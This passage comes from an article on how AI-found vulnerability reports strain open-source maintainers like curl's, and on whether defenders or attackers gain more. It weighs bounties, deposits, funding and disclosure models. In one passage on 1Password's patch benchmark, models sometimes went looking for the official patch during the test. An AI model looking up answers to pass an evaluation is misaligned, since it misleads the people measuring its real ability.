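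Laszka and colleagues built a model of why reporters send so much that is wrong. A reporter spends t hours searching and finds n suspected flaws, a share p of which are real. The reporter can then spend u hours checking them and drop the ones that turn out to be false. If the bounty for a valid report is B and an hour of the reporter's time is worth w, the reporter's gain is

B·p·n − w·(t + u)

In the model, checking is only a cost to the reporter, because it removes invalid reports, which the reporter loses nothing by sending, and adds no valid ones. The reporter's best choice of u is therefore zero, whatever the size of the bounty. A higher bounty makes reporters search longer and send more reports, both valid and invalid, so it can't improve precision by itself.

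The model then compares three rules. In the numerical example, one suspected flaw in five is real, and a valid report is worth ten times what it costs to process. The percentages show how much each rule, at its best setting, raises the organisation's net gain compared with the best bounty and no rule:

| Rule | All reporters equally good at checking | Some much worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accept reports only from people whose past reports were accurate enough | 70% | 31% |
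| Limit how many reports each person may send | 55% | 13% |
| Raise the bounty and deduct money for each invalid report | 69% | 52% |

Deductions work best in the mixed group because each reporter checks only as far as is worthwhile. An accuracy requirement forces people who are slow at checking either to spend too long on it or to leave. The limit on the number of reports is the riskiest rule, because setting it too low can leave the organisation worse off than having no rule.

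The team derived these gains from functions it chose, not from data, though it says other reasonable choices gave similar results. The model also fits curl's present situation poorly. It predicts no reports without a bounty, yet curl received more reports than ever after it stopped paying. It also assumes that a reporter who checks a finding learns whether it is valid, but curl's reporters now often check their findings with a working reproducer and still send bugs that the maintainers don't consider vulnerabilities.

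### Making the sender pay

A refundable deposit does the same job as a deduction for people whom the project owes nothing. If the reporter loses a deposit F on a wrong report, and sending costs s, then sending pays when

p > (s + F) / (B + F)

With the $5 cost and curl's old minimum bounty of $500, a deposit of about $82 raises the reporter's threshold for submitting from 1% to 15%. The deposit shifts the cost of a false report from the maintainers to the reporter, who can avoid it by checking the report before submitting it.

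Whether honest reporters would lose money on a deposit depends on which reports count as wrong. A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each bug accepted as real, so a reporter would break even if half their reports were accepted. Earlier in 2026, curl's team confirmed 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, and about another 43% described a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. An average reporter would gain about $2 per report if any real bug counted and lose about $7 if only vulnerabilities did. A deposit would also shut out people who have no spare money or no easy way to send it, and those who happen to find one flaw and have nothing to gain from reporting it. Stenberg considered the idea in 2025 and called it a rather hostile step for an open project. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling the money.

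Reputation rules penalize bad reports by limiting the sender's future access instead of charging money. HackerOne lowers a user's standing when a project closes a report as not applicable, but this matters little to someone who can open a new account. A project could instead refuse reports from people without a record. Most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to it before, so this rule would turn away most honest reporters along with the careless ones. A milder rule would allow each unknown reporter one open report at a time. This wouldn't affect a newcomer who has found only one flaw, but a researcher who has found twenty real ones would have to wait to report the rest, which would delay fixes for curl's users.

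Curl's maintainers favour asking reporters to do more work on each report. Stenberg wants a reproducer, a patch, the earliest affected version and a first paragraph written by a human, because the maintainers must do whatever the reporter leaves out. Models can now produce a reproducer from "just a prompt or two", so including one no longer shows effort, but it still saves the maintainers time. The human-written paragraph may be the better screen, because someone who doesn't understand the finding can't easily summarise it.

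If the project turned these requests into requirements, it would lose reports of real flaws that are hard to trigger, such as missing permission checks. Requiring a patch would exclude people who can recognise a flaw but can't write C, and encourage others to submit whatever patch their model suggests. One of the patches sent to curl in November would have created a vulnerability.

### Making somebody else pay

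The owner of a scanner can pay for the checking before any maintainer sees a report. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot did this, and in June OpenAI's cooperation with Trail of Bits gave curl a week of a security engineer's time. The owner then bears the cost of its own false alarms and has a reason to reduce them. But flaws go unreported while the owner's reviewers catch up. In November, tens of thousands of Anthropic's candidates were still waiting for review. Maintainers also still have to judge the reports against their own policy. If projects accepted only reports that a firm had checked, individuals who find flaws on their own would be shut out.

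With opt-in scanning, such as Anthropic's OSS Scanner, maintainers still check the reports, but they decide whether to take on that work. Outside reporters lose nothing. Real findings go unsent only for projects that never sign up, and these probably include many with nobody left to read reports. Staying out also gives maintainers little protection, because it stops reports from only one sender. Stenberg expects that, if curl hadn't joined, other people with similar tools would have found the same 45 problems and reported them separately.

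Handling reports in public spreads the work among volunteers, who can comment on a report, test a patch or correct an advisory. It also puts users at risk, because attackers can read about a flaw weeks before the release that fixes it. Curl therefore limits the practice to flaws below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges that each report takes no less work, so the gain depends on how many outsiders help.

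Funding maintainers moves the cost of checking reports to the software's users without shutting out honest reports. The cost is small compared with the software's value. At one report a day and $600 per report, curl's checking would cost about $220,000 a year. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) summarises an article for the Association for Computing Machinery that compares two organisations supporting open-source software. In 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million and the volunteer-based Apache Software Foundation took in $2.4 million. Curl doesn't belong to any such organisation and depends largely on companies that buy support contracts.

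Most users never pay, because they get the fixes anyway. The July pause was a small test of this, since a support contract was the only way to have curl's developers look at a vulnerability that month. Stenberg reports that no new customers signed up, and concludes that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have expected others to pay, or their purchasing departments may have needed more than a month. In May, Stenberg asked companies to fund more developers, but wrote that it was already a little late for the short term.

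## Whether defenders gain more than attackers

Paying people to check reports makes sense only if users end up safer. Attackers can run the same models on the same open-source code, and a mistake harms an attacker much less than it harms a maintainer.

### What a false alarm costs each side

Suppose an attacker has the imaginary project's list of 216 alerts, 16 of which are real. The attacker needs only one working flaw and, checking the alerts in random order, reaches the first real one after about 13 alerts on average. The project's engineers have to read all 216. At half an hour per alert, the attacker spends about $480 and the project spends $8,100.

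The attacker probably spends even less, because they don't have to decide whether an alert is a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or documented behaviour. A model can write an attack for each alert and run it against a private copy of the program, and the attacker discards the attacks that fail. If each attempt costs $2 and a working attack is worth $2,000, the attacker breaks even when only one alert in a thousand leads to a working attack.

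Defenders can also automate trials that try to trigger each suspected flaw, as Mozilla did for Firefox. If the trials fail to trigger a third of the real flaws, an attacker loses little, but a defender who dismisses those flaws leaves them in the code. Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find.

Attackers have costs of their own. Most flaws don't give control of a machine by themselves, and a failed attempt on a real target can alert its owner. Defenders also have several advantages:

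- A company can scan private source code that attackers can't read. The benefit of secrecy is disputed, because publishing code also lets more people look for flaws on the users' behalf.
- Maintainers know their system. Even a list of its memory functions raised Claude Code's recall in Li and colleagues' test.
- Some defenders get new models first, as the Glasswing partners did with Mythos Preview. But Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, so this is only a head start.
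- One fix can protect every user, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately.

### Rescorla's condition

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that finding a flaw can leave users worse off. A flaw does no harm while nobody knows about it, but once a vendor announces it with a patch, every attacker can learn of it, and machines without the patch are exposed. If the flaw is kept quiet instead, attackers might find it themselves. They would then use it privately for a while, until somebody noticed and the public announcement followed anyway.

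Let C_priv be the cost of break-ins during the private period, C_pub the cost of break-ins after the announcement, and p the chance that attackers would find the flaw if its finder kept quiet. Disclosure reduces the expected cost of break-ins only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

which is the same as

p × C_priv > (1 − p) × C_pub

The left side is the expected cost of the private attacks that disclosure prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of the public attacks it causes by revealing a flaw that attackers would never have found. If public attacks would cost $1 million and private ones $200,000, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when p is above 83%. If automatic updates cut the cost of public attacks to $100,000, the threshold falls to 33%.

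Finding a flaw therefore helps defenders when someone else would otherwise have found it, the fix works, and users install the fix before attackers use the announcement. A broken or late fix raises C_pub. If these conditions fail, V, the value of finding a real flaw, can be negative, and then the audit isn't worthwhile at any precision.

Rescorla also considered the case in which attackers eventually find every flaw. Disclosure then only brings the public attacks forward, and most people would rather bear a cost later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by attackers has to be at least 12% more costly than discovery by researchers for early disclosure to be worthwhile. At a discount rate of 12%, it has to be 52% more costly. Rescorla doubted that the gap reached even 10%, because private attacks tend to come to light within about a month, while many machines stay unpatched for much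 longer.

Rescorla found no good evidence that finding flaws was worth the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching and recovery. The argument is about routinely publishing new flaws of familiar kinds, and Rescorla acknowledged that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. The argument also assumes that a fix reveals the flaw. A company with private code may be able to hide a fix in a routine update, though attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program.

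### Whether flaws run out

If a program has a limited number of flaws, each repair leaves fewer for attackers to find, and attackers are more likely to find any particular flaw that remains. If the supply is practically endless, a repair changes little. Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in a public vulnerability database and couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate. The reading of the data most favourable to depletion implied that half of a program's flaws would be found in roughly three years.

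*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found stronger evidence of depletion in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. The study followed fifteen versions over 7.5 years. Of the reported vulnerabilities, 62% had been in the code since before the study began, and the rate at which people reported them fell significantly. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with age, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code.

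A falling count can also mean that people stopped looking, or that they had found everything their methods could find. The record of curl suggests the latter. By November 2026 the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, about a third of all those in the project's thirty-year history. The models found flaws that earlier tools and readers had missed; the code hadn't suddenly got worse. The number of flaws that can be found therefore depends on who is looking, and each better model may increase it. Stenberg notes that the project also keeps adding flaws as it fixes bugs and adds features.

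### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. A program has N flaws. Attackers find A of them at random, defenders find D, and the attackers can use only those that the defenders missed. The expected number of usable flaws, for A and D up to N, is

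A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers can expect to have 9 that defenders don't know about. That number rises to 25 if each side finds 50, then falls to 9 at 90 and zero at 100. Finding more flaws on both sides therefore helps attackers at first, because the two sides rarely find the same ones, but later helps defenders, because they have found nearly everything.

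The model assumes that defenders fix whatever they find. Glasswing's maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws by November 2026, a share that will rise as more fixes arrive. If defenders fix a share g of their finds, the number of usable flaws becomes A × (N − g·D) / N:

| Flaws each side finds (of 100) | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all their finds | Usable if they fix 12% |
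|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the last column, the balance never shifts in defenders' favour. With equal effort on both sides, it does so only if defenders fix more than half of the flaws they find. Better scanners alone can therefore leave users worse off, and a team with a backlog of confirmed flaws gains more from fixing them than from running another scan.

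The model also simplifies by assuming that no new flaws are added over time and that attackers and defenders find flaws independently of each other. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they suggested in 2019 that this might happen more often with highly optimised tools than with people working in their own ways.

### How often two people find the same flaw

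When a critic objected in 2004 that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla replied that the question needed more study. Ozment later found strong anecdotal evidence that people working independently rediscover flaws.

Two larger estimates followed in 2017. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides by Herr and Ablon (2017), reports a study by the research organisation RAND that compared a private collection of flaws with those that became public. Outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws a year, and a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. If that rate were constant, a third of the flaws would become public within 6.9 years. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and put rediscovery at 12.7% overall, ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for Android. For those two products,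 more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure.

AI appears to have raised the rate at which different groups find the same flaw. In the mailing-list thread *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), Greg KH, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix. A Red Hat engineer described duplicates from independent groups during the embargo, the period in which a project keeps a flaw secret while preparing the fix. Douglas Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote that perhaps a third of its valid security bugs were reported more than once. According to etn.se's *New problem*, curl and the traffic-balancing program HAProxy have received reports of the same flaw several days in a row. Stenberg adds that AI-written duplicates now match each other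 in more detail than two human reports ever would.

One participant in the thread, writing as ROI AI, disagreed and had seen little evidence of duplicates. They had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project without hearing that any was already known. That is a small sample, and the maintainers can judge better because they see all the incoming reports, but none of them published counts.

The 18 Glasswing findings that projects had already patched when Anthropic reported them are firmer evidence, because the ledger identifies each one. By comparison, the ledger marked 202 findings as fixed at the time. The 18 understate rediscovery because they exclude flaws that others had found but kept secret, or had reported to maintainers who hadn't yet acted.

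Putting these rates into Rescorla's condition shows how much they matter:

| Basis | Chance of rediscovery | Private attacks must cost at least |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, one year | 5.7% | 16.5 times the public ones |
| Herr and colleagues, all products | 12.7% | 6.9 times |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 21.9% | 3.6 times |
| Bagnall, Samba in 2026 | about 33% | 2 times |
| Hypothetical | 80% | a quarter |

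These rates cover different periods, and most count flaws found by honest reporters, whereas p is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw at any time in the software's life. That chance could be higher than these rates, since Samba's duplicates came from only a few weeks of reports, while attackers have years. It could also be lower, if few attackers search. Still, if two honest reporters find the same flaw within days, an attacker with the same model could find it too, so keeping it secret won't protect users for long.

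Jacob Bachmeyer, another participant in the thread, advises projects to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public. Bagnall objects that models also make it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement. So even if some people already know about a flaw, it still helps if everyone who ships the software releases the fix at the same time.

Duplicates can also help with triage. Bagnall writes that each of Samba's invalid reports has so far been invalid in a different way. Suppose that 15% of reports are real, that a third of the real ones arrive twice, and that 2% of the false ones do. A report that arrives twice then has about a 75% chance of being real. ROI AI similarly says that duplicates show which flaws to fix first. The signal would weaken if many reporters used the same model, because models can repeat a mistake from scan to scan, as Claude did with the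 non-existent SQL injection.

### Patches that don't work

In a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), the password-manager company 1Password tested how well models repair software vulnerabilities. The researchers chose six recent vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, Chrome and the mail server Exim. In Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, one of the researchers says they wanted severe flaws less than two months old, so that the models wouldn't remember the real fix from training. Each complete fix also had to change several files, functions or routes through the code.

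1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, using nine prompts in three set-ups. Some prompts contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, as a real bug report might. The team dropped 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had gone looking for the official patch. The other 6,080 came out as follows:

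| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% to succeed. Correct, carefully checked guidance raised the share of clean fixes only to 31%, and wrong guidance lowered it to 15%. So a confident but mistaken report does harm even after somebody accepts it. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the known attack without removing the underlying weakness. For a flaw in the Spring AI library, for example, both models often filtered out certain characters before the input reached an unsafe function instead of replacing the function, which was the right fix.

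An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch takes nearly four attempts and about $10 in fees. Someone also has to review the patches to find the clean one, which costs about $144 at half an hour per patch.

These results are probably worse than a typical project would see. The team picked flaws that are hard to fix, while the Coverity fixes in the study by Imtiaz and colleagues changed a median of four lines. 1Password also acknowledges criticism that default settings, cost limits and misleading prompts may have held the models back. Anthropic responded that a patching system should test its patches by running them and that experts should make the final decision. Such tests help but miss some bad patches. Many of Claude Code's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge flaws passed them and were still wrong.

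A bad patch is particularly harmful after disclosure because attackers can learn from the advisory where to look, while users who have installed the update believe they are safe.

### From patch to installed update

Even a good patch protects users only once it is running. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to update. Attackers don't have to wait for those details, because they can see what the patch changed. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos greatly reduce the time and cost of turning a flaw into an attack, which makes delays in updating more dangerous.

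The delay varies widely between systems. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of OpenStack, a platform for running cloud servers, while their own workstations update curl automatically. Some copies of curl have no obvious person to update them. Stenberg (2026), *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, and the posts around it describe a large US power company that asked for help with an outdated copy of curl's library, which a security scanner had found in a Windows system folder. Thousands of Windows applications include their own copy of the library, and only whoever built a copy can safely replace it. Stenberg could only advise the company to find out which application had installed it.

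"One fix protects all users" is therefore true of software that updates itself, such as a browser or a web service, but much less true of a library included in other products. C_pub can be close to zero for a web service run by one company, because the company installs the fix before announcing anything. It may stay high for years for the library in the power company's folder.

### What attackers did in 2026

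Rescorla worried that publishing flaws would help attackers. CyberScoop reports that in the first half of 2026, Garrity at VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with the help of AI, and that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). The share was about the same for all vulnerabilities in that period, but the same share of a larger number of flaws means more attacks in total.

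The count covers published flaws that defenders found with AI, so it leaves out any that attackers found with AI and kept to themselves. It also ends before the autumn. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The centre described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

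If that is right, attackers have so far gained mainly by doing familiar things faster, and a secret supply of new flaws has played little part. Installing existing patches would then protect most organisations more than another audit would. The evidence is weaker for skilled attackers, because defenders are least likely to notice attacks that use unpublished flaws.

### The long run and the interim

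The optimistic case rests mostly on new code. A flaw that an AI auditor catches before release needs no announcement or update, so C_pub is zero and finding it always helps. The best models that Yang and colleagues tested caught about three quarters of the vulnerabilities in proposed changes. In old code, any given model can find only a limited number of flaws, so if both sides use similar models, defenders who fix what they find also remove many of the flaws that attackers would find. Mozilla made hundreds of Firefox fixes within weeks, which shows that a well-staffed owner can work through such a list. Anthropic expects that important software will eventually be much harder to attack than it is now. It sells the tools this would depend on, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports the same conclusion, as long as the fixes keep up.

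The argument that the interim is dangerous rests on fewer assumptions. Tens of thousands of candidate flaws are waiting for review, maintainers have little time, and attackers can run the same searches today. Stenberg wrote in April that it was probably a good time for "the bad guys", who could find the flaws before projects had fixed them and users had updated. Anthropic also describes the present as a risky period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly.

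The interim may also recur with each better model. In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-6 sol found many flaws that its predecessor had missed, so the next generation of models may find more flaws in code that the last one cleaned. Early access gives defenders a head start each time, but its value depends on how many fixes they can finish and install before attackers catch up. Browser users may be exposed for days, while the power company will be exposed until somebody works out which program put the file there.
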